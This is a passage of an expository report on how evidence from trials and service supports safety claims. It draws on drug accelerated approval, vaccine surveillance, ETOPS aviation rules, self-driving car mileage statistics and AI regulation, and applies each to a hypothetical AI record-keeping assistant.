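The advisory committee voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not verified a benefit. It voted 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the available evidence did not show Makena to be effective, and 14 to 1 against keeping it on the market during another trial. Several members pointed out that nobody had proved the drug useless. Witten records that one described the position as "where we were before anything was studied". The committee wanted the approval withdrawn because the evidence no longer supported the claim that Makena worked, not because the claim had been shown to be false.

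Early use may also have made the evidence harder to get. The hormone had largely become standard care in the United States, and the FDA asked for only 10% of the trial's participants to come from North America. In the end, 23% came from the United States, and the company later cited differences between the women in the two trials as a reason to discount the result. At the hearing, the patient representative said that if Makena were on the market, she would find a way to get it rather than join a trial where she might get a placebo. But another member feared that women would be reluctant to join a trial of a drug the FDA had withdrawn.

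In December 2022 Congress passed the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023, which lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. By the date of approval the FDA must specify the trial's conditions, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report on progress every 180 days. The Act also changed the withdrawal procedure, and an FDA spokesperson quoted by Medical Xpress (2024) said the agency could now act more quickly. The new procedure didn't apply to Makena, because its withdrawal had already begun. Requiring an early start wouldn't have prevented the long wait for Makena's results, since its trial began 15 months before approval and still took almost nine years.

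### Watching for harm from vaccines

Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. The Vaccine Safety Datalink looks for such effects in the records of patients who receive new vaccines. *Kaiser Permanente Vaccine Study Center* describes it as a collaboration of nine US medical care organisations. Since 2005 it has used rapid cycle analysis, in which researchers choose adverse events to watch and compare their rates after the new vaccine with those in a comparison group. They repeat the comparison as data arrive, using a sequential test that accounts for the repetition.

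Before relying on the method, its developers tried it on old data. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that it readily found the known link between an early rotavirus vaccine and intussusception, a dangerous blockage of the bowel. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a similar test by other researchers, using insurance records of about 8 million people over six years. It found four of five known drug risks and flagged neither of the two drugs included as negative controls.

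The Datalink later found a real problem with MMRV, a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox given in one injection. *Combination Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Vaccine in Healthy Children* reports that studies after release found about twice the risk of seizures in the one to two weeks after a first dose of MMRV. The comparison was with children of the same age who received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, with or without a separate chickenpox injection. The FDA had licensed MMRV in September 2005, and the US government's vaccine advisers heard about the seizures in February 2008, so detection took at most about two and a half years.

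Controlled trials had shown no significant difference in seizures, which is unsurprising because seizures are rare. Suppose the new vaccine raises the risk from 4 in 10,000 to 8 in 10,000. In a trial with 2,000 children per group, there would be, on average, about two seizures in the new-vaccine group and one in the other. With 50,000 children per group, there would be about 40 and 20.

These children are not assigned to a vaccine at random, so the groups may differ in ways that affect the results. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* notes that rapid cycle analysis can usually correct for such differences only to a limited extent, and recommends following it with a large, well-designed study.

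The company with the record-keeping assistant could also use a comparison group. In a small pilot, it might randomly assign half the requests to the assistant and half to clerks, then count customers' complaints about missing records. If customers notice one ruined record in five, whoever ruined it, the complaints understate both failure rates by the same factor, so the company can tell which is higher without knowing the recall. The comparison would be misleading, though, if the assistant's mistakes were harder to notice than the clerks'.

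### Changes approved in advance

Medical software changes more often than a vaccine does, and a company may want to update it every few months. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan. It reviews the planned changes as part of the original application, and the manufacturer can then make them without applying again (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024). The guidance first covered only machine learning, but the final version covers AI more broadly (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025).

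According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan has three parts. It describes the planned changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their effects.

For example, a hypothetical manufacturer sells software that finds strokes on brain scans. Its plan allows retraining on images from new types of scanner. Before releasing each update, the manufacturer must be 95% confident that the software finds at least 90% of strokes, based on 500 stroke scans never used to train it. An update that finds 470 of the strokes passes, but one that finds 455 (91%) fails, because software with a true rate below 90% could score that well by chance. The manufacturer would also need a limit on false alarms, since software that flagged every scan would find every stroke.

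Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), planned changes should be specific and keep the device within its intended use, and the manufacturer must be able to test them. Retraining for a new scanner could qualify, but using the software to find brain tumours would need a new application. A plan to "improve performance" in general would be too vague. The manufacturer does not release an update that fails its test.

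The approach works well when a change has a limited effect that the manufacturer can measure. The record-keeping assistant's company could write a similar plan that covers edits to its prompts but not new tools or permissions. Retraining the language model fits less well, because the plan would need tests for unintended effects as well as the intended one. It would also need far more than 500 cases to check a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

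### Approving the developer

The FDA has also considered giving more weight to a company's record. In 2017 it launched a software precertification pilot, which RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* describes as a way to clear products according to how far regulators trusted the manufacturer. Under the process set out in FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, the FDA would assess the organisation, decide whether a product needed review before sale and, if so, carry out a shorter review. Data from real use would then show whether the product remained safe and effective.

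The pilot ended in September 2022. The FDA concluded that fast-changing medical software could benefit from a new regulatory framework, but that Congress would have to legislate for it, according to Nelson Mullins' *FDA Concludes Software Pre-Cert Pilot Program, Noting Federal Legislative Action is Needed*. The agency conceded that it lacked the legal authority to create the programme as first planned. Its conclusion does not settle whether a trusted company's next product is likely to be safe. Littlewood and Strigini's rule implies that a short run of good products is only limited evidence that the next one will be.

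In September 2025, the FDA still had no settled method for measuring how AI devices perform in use, and it asked the public which measures people use, where the data come from and what should prompt a closer look. Through its workshops, NIST had already found similar gaps in the monitoring of AI systems generally.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Bakirtzis and colleagues use drug approval as a model for dynamic certification, and the comparison fits best for an AI system with one job. A drug's approval specifies a dose, a group of patients and a disease, so researchers know whom to study and what to count. The record-keeping assistant can be described in a similar way, with one kind of serious failure and a known number of interactions. But a general-purpose model may write software for one user and discuss symptoms with the next. No single trial could cover both uses, and a good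 result in one would be little evidence of how the model performs in the other.

The evidence before release also differs. Even the European cancer drugs with about 100 patients had been through clinical trials, and regulators had judged their surrogate endpoints good enough to act on. Developers often release general-purpose models on the basis of benchmarks and adversarial tests, without a controlled comparison of what happens to users. A benchmark score then serves as a surrogate endpoint, usually without an independent judgement that it predicts the outcome people care about. Liu's 43% is a reason to be cautious about surrogates, but it isn't an estimate for AI, because it measures whether drugs for serious diseases helped patients, while a safety claim concerns how often a model causes harm.

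Early drug approval also depends on need. Someone with an untreatable cancer may reasonably accept a drug that has less than even odds of helping, and they are the one who would benefit. Most new language models would be hard to justify under the EU's third and fourth conditions, because their users already have the previous model. A developer could make a better case for a tool that does something important no existing system can.

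In other respects, AI developers have an easier task. Makena's researchers had to find eligible women at 93 centres and wait for each pregnancy to end. The assistant's company can assign requests at random, collect thousands of results in a day, and switch off a hosted model within minutes. But a drug stays the same throughout a nine-year trial, whereas a developer would probably replace a model several times during the 49 months that the FDA typically allowed for a confirmatory study.

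The company could therefore use the European default with a much shorter term. It might fix the outcome measure in advance, then let the assistant run for 60 days, comparing it with clerks from the first day. If nobody had presented the result by day 60, the permission would expire, and a manager who wanted to keep the assistant running would have to make the case for it.

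## How do aviation and self-driving cars use evidence from service?

Before an airline can fly a twin-engine aircraft far out over an ocean, the manufacturer must get design approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for the particular combination of aircraft and engine. The airline must also get approval, by showing that it can maintain the aircraft and handle an emergency a long way from any airport. When these flights began, both approvals depended on how the aircraft had performed on less remote routes.

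Developers of self-driving cars also collect a service record. But fatal crashes, the failures people fear most, are so rare per mile that a test fleet can hardly measure how often they happen.

### How twin-engine aircraft earned longer routes

If one engine on a twin-engine aircraft stops, the crew has to reach an airport on the other. Regulators therefore limit how far the route may go from a suitable airport, measured in minutes of flying on one engine. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) gives the history. In 1936, an airline flying aircraft with two piston engines had to show that there were usable landing fields at least every 100 miles. A 1953 rule kept two- and three-engine aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport, and regulators exempted three-engine aircraft in 1964.

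As engines became more reliable, the FAA extended the limit in steps. Flights beyond the basic limit are known as ETOPS, or extended operations. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, the rule for manufacturers, now requires a lower rate of in-flight engine shutdowns for longer diversions:

| Permitted diversion on one engine | First allowed | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Equivalent to one shutdown in |
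|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 | 20,000 hours |
| Up to 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | 50,000 hours |
| 207 minutes, North Pacific only | 2000 | 0.02 | 50,000 hours |
| Beyond 180 minutes elsewhere | 2007 | 0.01 | 100,000 hours |

The rate is the world fleet's average over the previous 12 months, and the FAA can approve exceptions. A manufacturer can get the 120-minute approval with a rate between 0.02 and 0.05, but it must list corrective actions that would bring the rate down to 0.02.

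The FAA also usually limits approval beyond 180 minutes to a specific region, and airlines must still plan to stay within 180 minutes where they can. Airlines have worked this way for years, and it resembles the proposal by Bakirtzis and colleagues to certify pairs of uses and contexts.

Service data have also led the FAA to tighten its rules. Aircraft with three or four engines once flew long routes without comparable requirements. But operating data showed that they diverted about as often as twin-engine aircraft, and that they accounted for 33 of the 73 losses of cabin pressure at cruising height on one manufacturer's aircraft between 1980 and 2000. An extra engine doesn't help much with a fire or a loss of pressure, so the FAA extended many of the ETOPS requirements to passenger aircraft with more than two engines on routes beyond 180 minutes.

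### Counting near misses instead of accidents

An aircraft can fly on one engine, so a shutdown is usually a near miss. The accident to fear is losing both engines. Suppose each engine stops r times per hour and the two engines fail independently. The chance, per hour of flight, that one stops and the other follows during a diversion of t hours is about

2r × rt = 2r²t

At the highest shutdown rate permitted for each diversion length, the estimated risk per flight-hour is about 1 in 100 million for a two-hour diversion, 1 in 420 million for three hours, and 1 in 1.25 billion for four. The risk falls as diversions get longer because the permitted shutdown rate also falls, and halving that rate cuts the risk to a quarter.

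This formula lets a modest service record support a very strict claim. The FAA normally asks for 250,000 engine-hours before an approval based on service experience, which is 125,000 flight-hours for a twin-engine aircraft. If no aircraft lost both engines in that time, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the rate of such failures at about 1 in 42,000 flight-hours, which is far too high. The estimate from single shutdowns, using the shutdown rate for 180-minute approval, is 10,000 times lower.

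Nearly all of that improvement depends on the assumption that the engines fail independently. But the same mechanic may service both, and the FAA reports that some airlines have had shutdowns and diversions because staff serviced fluids incorrectly or overlooked high fluid consumption. If a mechanic makes the same mistake with the oil in both engines, the formula is badly wrong. Airlines therefore have to design their maintenance to reduce such errors, and trained staff normally check the aircraft within two to four hours before an extended flight.

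The FAA calls its overall approach "preclude and protect". Airlines try to prevent diversions, and also make sure the aircraft has enough fuel and working fire protection for the whole diversion and a suitable airport to land at. Even an aircraft with very reliable engines can't fly a route that could require a four-hour diversion if its cargo fire suppression lasts three hours.

### What the engine record must show

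In September 2026, FAA rules still required 250,000 engine-hours. Fifty twin-engine aircraft flying 12 hours a day would accumulate that many in about seven months. The FAA may accept fewer if the manufacturer has other evidence, such as experience with the engine on another aircraft, but a significant part of the record must come from the aircraft under review.

At the 180-minute limit, an engine type would have about five shutdowns in 250,000 hours, which is enough for a rough estimate of its rate. An engine with twice the permitted rate would average ten shutdowns, but about 7% of the time it would have five or fewer and pass. The FAA compares the observed average, rather than an upper bound on the true rate, with the limit. If it used a 95% upper bound, a fleet with five shutdowns would be rated at 0.042 per 1,000 hours and fail.

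The manufacturer also has to report each shutdown's cause, along with the engine's serial number and history, the weather and the phase of flight. It normally has to find a corrective action and show that it works, but not if it can't determine the cause, if no fix is technically feasible, or if the fleet already meets the limit for its level of approval (0.02 for anything up to 180 minutes). Unexplained shutdowns still count towards the rate.

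Airlines build up their own record. In the original scheme, an airline needed 12 consecutive months of experience with the aircraft and engine before it could fly 120-minute routes, then another 12 months on those routes before it could fly 180-minute ones. Because the requirement was in months rather than hours, an airline couldn't meet it faster by flying more aircraft, and each 12-month period included every season.

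### Approval without a service record

Manufacturers didn't want to wait years before airlines could use a new aircraft on the routes it was built for. The FAA's *Airworthiness standards* describes special conditions that the agency issued for the Boeing 777 in May 1994. These conditions let Boeing seek 180-minute approval at the same time as basic design approval, without the usual service experience.

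The current rule calls this route Early ETOPS. The manufacturer has to:

- go through relevant problems on its earlier aircraft and show what it has done to prevent them on the new one
- design the engines and related systems to prevent shutdowns
- test the complete engine installation, then take it apart and look for worn or damaged parts
- fly at least one aircraft on simulated long flights, including maximum-length diversions on one engine
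- track every problem it finds and tell the FAA how it proposes to fix it

Taking the engine apart after the test is much more informative than knowing only that it passed, because an engine may finish with a cracked part that would have failed a few hundred hours later. The record-keeping assistant's testers can examine its mistakes, but after 30,000 interactions without one, they can't take it apart to see which part was about to fail.

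A third route combines the two methods. It requires 15,000 engine-hours of service and most of the Early ETOPS work, with a smaller flight test. Even with no shutdowns, 15,000 hours only show that the shutdown rate is below about 0.2 per 1,000 engine-hours, which is ten times the limit for 180 minutes. The manufacturer's tests and design work must therefore provide most of the support for approval.

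Airlines have a similar shortcut. They can get approval without first building up service experience on the particular aircraft and engine if they show that their procedures are good enough. According to the FAA, most approvals granted between the introduction of this accelerated method and 2008 used it. Permission therefore depended more on the service record in the early years of ETOPS than in the later ones.

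### Duties after approval

Under FAA rules, a manufacturer that receives Early ETOPS approval must report and resolve problems during the first 250,000 engine-hours of service, the same amount of service it would otherwise have needed before approval. For a twin-engine aircraft, the requirement continues until the engine shutdown rate is within its limit and the FAA judges it stable.

Besides shutdowns, reportable problems include engines that don't produce the thrust the crew wants, lost or unavailable fuel, and the failure of a backup power source. Reporting a failed backup matters because the flight may have gone well without it.

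Makers of approved twin-engine aircraft and their engines must also send the FAA a monthly report on the world fleet, with the number of engine shutdowns, the 12-month shutdown rate, and a list of the airlines with their flight hours. The FAA therefore knows both how many failures occurred and how many hours were flown. The manufacturer has to investigate any shutdown that its design caused and report what it finds. Manufacturers with a good enough record can switch to quarterly reports.

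When a manufacturer makes a new version of an approved aircraft, the FAA can let it narrow this tracking. If the new version has a new type of engine, the manufacturer must track every problem relevant to the engine installation, but only problems in changed systems elsewhere in the aircraft. This way of deciding how much old evidence still counts is practical because engineers can usually tell which systems a change affects. That is much harder to tell after someone retrains a language model.

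A weakness of the reporting rule is that it doesn't automatically suspend long flights if the record gets worse. It requires manufacturers to send airlines instructions that will keep the fleet within its limit, but somebody has to decide whether to restrict long flights when the rate goes above that limit. Regulators can even ground an aircraft type, as they did with the Boeing 787, but that also requires a decision.

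A 12-month average can also delay the warning. Suppose an engine type has had 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, and a faulty batch of parts raises its rate to 0.04. If the fleet flies the same number of hours every month, the average takes four months to reach the 180-minute limit of 0.02. Monthly reports and investigations give engineers a chance to notice sooner. A withdrawal condition based on a yearly average would be useless for the assistant, which could ruin thousands of records before the average moved much.

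### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

Human drivers in the United States killed or were killed at a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they do at least as well. If a car has a probability R of getting through a mile without a death, the number of clean miles needed for confidence C is

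n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C at 95% and R at 0.9999999891, n is 275 million miles. The 3/n rule gives the same answer. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. At 50% confidence, a level carmakers sometimes use for components, the fleet would still need to drive about 64 million miles.

If there were one death, the developer would need about 435 million miles to reach the same bound. Kalra and Paddock regarded the failure-free case as a minimum, because real cars will have some fatal crashes.

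They then calculated that measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the same fleet. By their formula, a car that is really 20% safer than human drivers would need about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of proving it.

Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths. There were 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to support a claim about either. But a car is unlikely to drive that far without a crash, and a low crash rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, because a car might avoid nearly all minor collisions and still occasionally fail to detect a pedestrian at high speed.

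By 2020, Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, according to Zhao and colleagues. Over that distance, human drivers would have, on average, about 38 reported crashes and 15 reported injuries, but only 0.2 deaths. A record of that length can therefore provide useful evidence about crashes and injuries, but even if it included no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate.

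Waymo had also simulated more than 10 billion miles, exceeding the 8.8 billion in Kalra and Paddock's example. Simulated miles are equivalent to road miles as evidence only if the simulator reproduces the situations that lead to deaths, in the same proportions as on real roads.

Strong confidence before testing that the cars meet their safety goal can shorten the road test to 69 million miles, while weak confidence lengthens it. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a developer with only 10% prior confidence would need 476 million miles without a death. Unlike earlier versions, their method also works with records that include a few failures.

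### The cost of waiting

People die on the roads while regulators wait for better evidence. Kalra and David Groves, also at RAND, modelled 500 possible futures to estimate how many. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of them:

| | Release when slightly safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% better | About 90% better |
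| Time until self-driving cars cover 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release scenario, self-driving cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Waiting until 2040 therefore gives people a nearly perfect car five years later and leaves them without self-driving cars for the first 20 years.

Early release saved more lives over the long term in every future that Kalra and Groves examined, and over the short term in most of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that releasing cars when they are 10% better could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, even compared with Kalra and Groves's middle option of waiting until they are 75% better.

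These results assume that the cars are safer than human drivers at release, that they keep improving as they drive more, and that people go on buying them after the first fatal crashes. Kalra warned that a public backlash could stop the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life, and thought the best time for release was probably between the two extremes. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a self-driving vehicle company and previously worked on Google's project, and said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the research.

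Kalra and Groves also acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had become 10% safer, which is a serious problem for any rule based on their result. By Kalra and Paddock's formula for deaths, a car that is 10% safer would have to be driven about 22 billion miles for an even chance of showing the difference. That would take the test fleet of 100 cars about 1,000 years.

But if such cars made up 1% of American driving, they would cover that distance in about nine months. Human drivers would cause about 243 deaths over the same miles. If the cars turned out to be 10% more dangerous than human drivers instead of 10% safer, they would cause about 24 more deaths. Whoever approves the release has to justify those extra deaths, but the harm is small compared with the possible benefit of learning that the cars are safer. If the cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers,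 they would cause about nine deaths a day instead of one, and people would notice before the nine months were up.

So the case for early release is strongest when a new system would probably be safer than the existing danger it replaces, and its worst plausible performance would be only slightly worse. Positive trust balance similarly requires a good expected result before release. The argument is much weaker for an AI model that creates a new danger. If nobody is dying because the model is unavailable, delaying its release doesn't do the same harm.

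### What the records leave out

Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers requires crash records for both, and either set can be wrong. Kalra and Paddock cite a study suggesting that many human crashes never reach the official statistics. Correcting for this raises the human rate from 190 to 382 crashes per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet with a rate of 250 would look worse than human drivers before the correction and better after it.

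The crash rate of Google's early self-driving cars depends on which crashes are counted. The cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 and were involved in 11 crashes, or about 850 per 100 million miles. Seven of these were too minor for California to require a report, and counting only the other four gives a rate of about 310. Only the second rate is at all comparable with the rate of reported human crashes, and four crashes are too few to make it reliable. The cars also had trained drivers ready to take over, so the record reflects the performance of the car and driver together.

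Developers can track events that happen more often than crashes, such as disengagements, in which a human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues used 51 months of Waymo's data to forecast how often disengagements would happen. They found such forecasts useful for planning tests, but warned against using a falling rate as evidence of safety. Test drivers who trust the car more may intervene less, even when they should intervene. A company that wants good figures can also tell its drivers to take over less quickly.

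A safety performance indicator, as Koopman and Wagner use the term, should be harder to misread because the developer links it to a specific claim in the safety case. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, gives developers and reviewers a structure for examining the evidence behind such claims. If the claim is that the car avoids collisions, the disengagement rate is a poor indicator because it also depends on how nervous the driver is. The number of times the car came within a metre of a cyclist would be a more direct measure, provided somebody checked that the sensors recorded those events correctly.

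### When a cautious calculation is not cautious

Missing details in a log can do more damage than they seem to. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studied a safety monitor that decides whether to intervene or let a self-driving car continue. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a danger. A detailed log records which kind of failure happened, while a coarse log records only that the monitor failed.

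The analysis used conservative Bayesian inference. When the monitor had no failures, this was safe with either log, and both logs required the same amount of evidence. But after a single failure, the coarse log could lead to a much more optimistic conclusion than the detailed one, even though the method is meant to be conservative.

Suppose the failure was a missed danger. The assessor's beliefs allow for the possibility that a good monitor fails only by raising false alarms. If so, a missed danger is strong evidence that this monitor isn't a good one. An assessor who knows only that there was one failure can't draw that conclusion, because the failure might have been a false alarm. The calculation is conservative about the failure rate but ignores the type of failure.

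In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the monitor made about 900 billion correct decisions and then failed once. Regaining 95% confidence took about 10 trillion more correct decisions with a detailed log, and roughly a thousandth as many with a coarse one. If the assessor thought a good monitor might never make one of the two kinds of error, no number of further successes could restore confidence once the type of failure was known.

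The numbers illustrate the method and don't come from a real fleet. When failure types are missing from the records, Salako and Muhammad suggest repeating the calculation for every possible combination of them and using the lowest confidence. This keeps the result conservative but may leave the assessor with no confidence at all, so it is better to record the type of each failure in the first place.

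If the monitor makes the car brake and there is no crash, even a good log can't show whether there would have been one otherwise. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened, and the result depends on how they expect the other drivers to have behaved. The study assumes that the simulation is correct.

The company with the record-keeping assistant has the same difficulty when a clerk rejects a proposed change. It could record the rejection as a prevented failure, but the clerk may have been wrong. It should also record whether a bad change deleted a record, altered it or exposed it to someone else. If it logs only the number of errors each week, it may miss the first sign of a new and more serious kind of failure, even if its calculations look cautious.

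### What carries over to AI models

An engine-hour is a fairly consistent unit. A mile is less consistent, since a mile on an empty motorway tests a car less than a mile past a school. An interaction with a general-purpose model can be almost anything, so its developer would have to count interactions separately for each use, and many of those counts might be too small to support a strict claim.

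The crew also knows when an engine has stopped, whereas a customer may not know that a record is missing. Before an AI company copies aviation's limits on failure rates, it needs to know its monitor's recall, the share of failures the monitor detects. With 20% recall, the alarm would have to go off when the detected failure rate reaches a fifth of the rate the company will tolerate.

Aviation's reporting system would be easier to copy. An AI developer could report its numbers of failures and interactions to an outside body each month, along with the cause of each serious failure. The outside body would also need access to the original logs. Under the ETOPS rule, the manufacturer investigates its own design and reports to the FAA, so even in aviation the first account comes from the company with the most to lose. Independent investigators matter more for AI than for aviation because people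 may disagree about whether a failure happened and whether the model, the user or the surrounding software caused it.

Stopping a hosted model is technically easier than grounding a fleet, because no aircraft have to land and no passengers are stranded, but in both cases someone has to decide to do it.

AI developers also face a problem that aviation largely avoids, which is that usage can accumulate too quickly to cover a representative range of conditions. At full traffic, the assistant would pass any reasonable minimum number of interactions within days, but those days may not include the end of the tax year, a holiday rush or an attacker who has spent a month studying it. The company could follow the FAA in requiring both a minimum number of interactions and a minimum period, such as a full billing cycle. If the company retrained the assistant every few weeks, some versions would never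 complete that period, which is a reason to retrain less often or keep those versions on narrower permissions.

The most useful lesson from ETOPS is probably to count the failures that come before the serious one. Suppose the assistant makes a bad change in at most 1 interaction in 100, and the mechanism that saves the old version fails at most once in 1,000 changes. If the two failures are independent, they coincide and ruin a record at most once in 100,000 interactions. The company could support the first figure with 300 interactions free of bad changes and the second with 3,000 successful restorations, instead of testing the whole system 300,000 times.

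As with the two engines, the assumption most likely to fail is that the failures are independent. A trick that makes the assistant delete a record might also make it delete the saved copy. The FAA requires an ETOPS aircraft to have at least three independent sources of electrical power, and the company should likewise keep the saved copies in a separate account that the assistant can't reach. It would also have to test what happens when both systems are under strain at once, such as when a full disk stops the copies from saving while the assistant keeps changing records.

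## What do AI laws, standards and developers' policies require, and who checks?

Most safety testing of AI models still takes place inside the companies that build them, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026. Laws, standards and company policies mostly call for some evidence before release and some monitoring afterwards. They differ more in who examines the evidence and who can stop a deployment:

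| | Evidence before release | Monitoring afterwards | Trigger for reassessment | Who can stop deployment | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Conformity assessment | A monitoring plan and reports of serious incidents | A substantial modification | National authorities | Usually the provider, sometimes a notified body |
| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Model evaluations and a risk assessment | Reports of serious incidents | Under the Code of Practice, anything that undermines the risk assessment | The European Commission | The developer and, under the Code, outside evaluators |
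| ETSI TS 104 008 | Measurements against thresholds | The same measurements, repeated | A date, or an event such as a model update | Nobody, as it is a voluntary specification | The provider or a third party |
| US state laws | A published safety framework | Incident reports in California and New York | In California, a new or substantially modified model | California's attorney general can seek penalties, but a release needs no approval | The developer and, in Illinois, an outside auditor |
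| Developers' own policies | Capability tests, then safeguards or a safety case above a threshold | The developer's own monitoring | Usually a more capable model | The company's leaders | The developer, with outsiders where it sees fit |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, or if it is used for one of the sensitive purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, lending or policing. The record-keeping assistant would probably not be high-risk in an ordinary shop, but it would be if a welfare office used it to decide who qualifies for benefits.

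Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. For AI in a regulated product, the assessment is part of the product's existing approval process and may involve a notified body. For nearly all the listed purposes, the provider does the assessment itself. Biometric systems are the main exception, but even their providers can avoid a notified body by following official EU standards. The Act's four-year certificates will therefore be uncommon. A provider that assesses itself signs a declaration with no expiry date.

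The Act sets no maximum failure rate. The provider must reduce the risks, judge the remaining risk acceptable, and state the system's accuracy in the instructions. Two providers could judge the same number of wrongly refused benefits very differently, and both could still declare that their systems comply.

A provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance with the requirements, or one that alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider described in the original assessment don't count as substantial. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans, except that for most listed purposes no outsider approves the plan. If the welfare office's supplier had described monthly retraining on new application forms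 in the original assessment, it could retrain the assistant without another assessment, but using the assistant to detect fraud would require a new one.

After release, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. It must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, within 10 days if somebody has died, and within two days if the incident is widespread or disrupts critical infrastructure. A provider whose monitoring misses most failures will therefore have few incidents to report. National authorities can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system.

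None of these duties applies yet. The EU had planned to apply them first to the listed purposes, in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect that July and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models because they have no single intended purpose to assess. These rules have applied since August 2025. The strictest cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They don't need permission to release a model, but the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026, and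 can fine a developer or require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. A developer that signs its safety chapter writes a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable, and sends it to the Commission's AI Office around the time of release. The rules for updating the report are close to the re-evaluation triggers that DeepMind's external reviewers recommended:

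- The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples include further training, new tools, a serious incident, or evidence that the original tests don't reflect real use.
- If the developer is about to release a change that has this effect, it must finish the update first.
- For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed.

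Under that last exception, the six-month deadline doesn't require a review when outsiders discover a new kind of attack on an unchanged model. A review is then required only if the developer decides that the attack undermines its original argument.

The Code also requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). A developer can skip this external testing if it shows that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early enough and found no suitable evaluator. The first exemption is another "no worse" argument, which is hard to defend after retraining.

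### A standard for repeated assessment

In Europe, a technical specification from the standards body ETSI comes closest to turning continuing tests into a formal procedure. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes how ETSI TS 104 008 works:

1. The provider gathers every requirement that applies to its system, from laws, contracts and its own policies, into one specification.
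2. It translates them into risks, measurements and thresholds that software can check automatically.
3. A trigger starts an assessment. It may be a date on a schedule, or an event such as a model update, a shift in the data or odd behaviour.
4. Software collects evidence, such as logs, test results and samples of data, compares it with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status.
5. If staff correct a problem, the next assessment measures whether the correction worked.

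Named people are responsible for each system's risks. The provider can review the results itself or give an outside auditor access to the evidence. A certification body can also use the evidence, so a certificate can reflect how the system behaves now instead of how it behaved on the day of the audit.

The status is only as reliable as the measurements behind it. If the provider sets a threshold for detected failures without allowing for the failures its monitor misses, the system can keep its good status while failing far more often than claimed. The provider also chooses the measurements and runs the software that collects the evidence. An outside auditor who sees only the reports could easily miss a badly chosen threshold, so the auditor should check how the provider set it.

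### State laws and a voluntary accord in the United States

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI, every quarter by default. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

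New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

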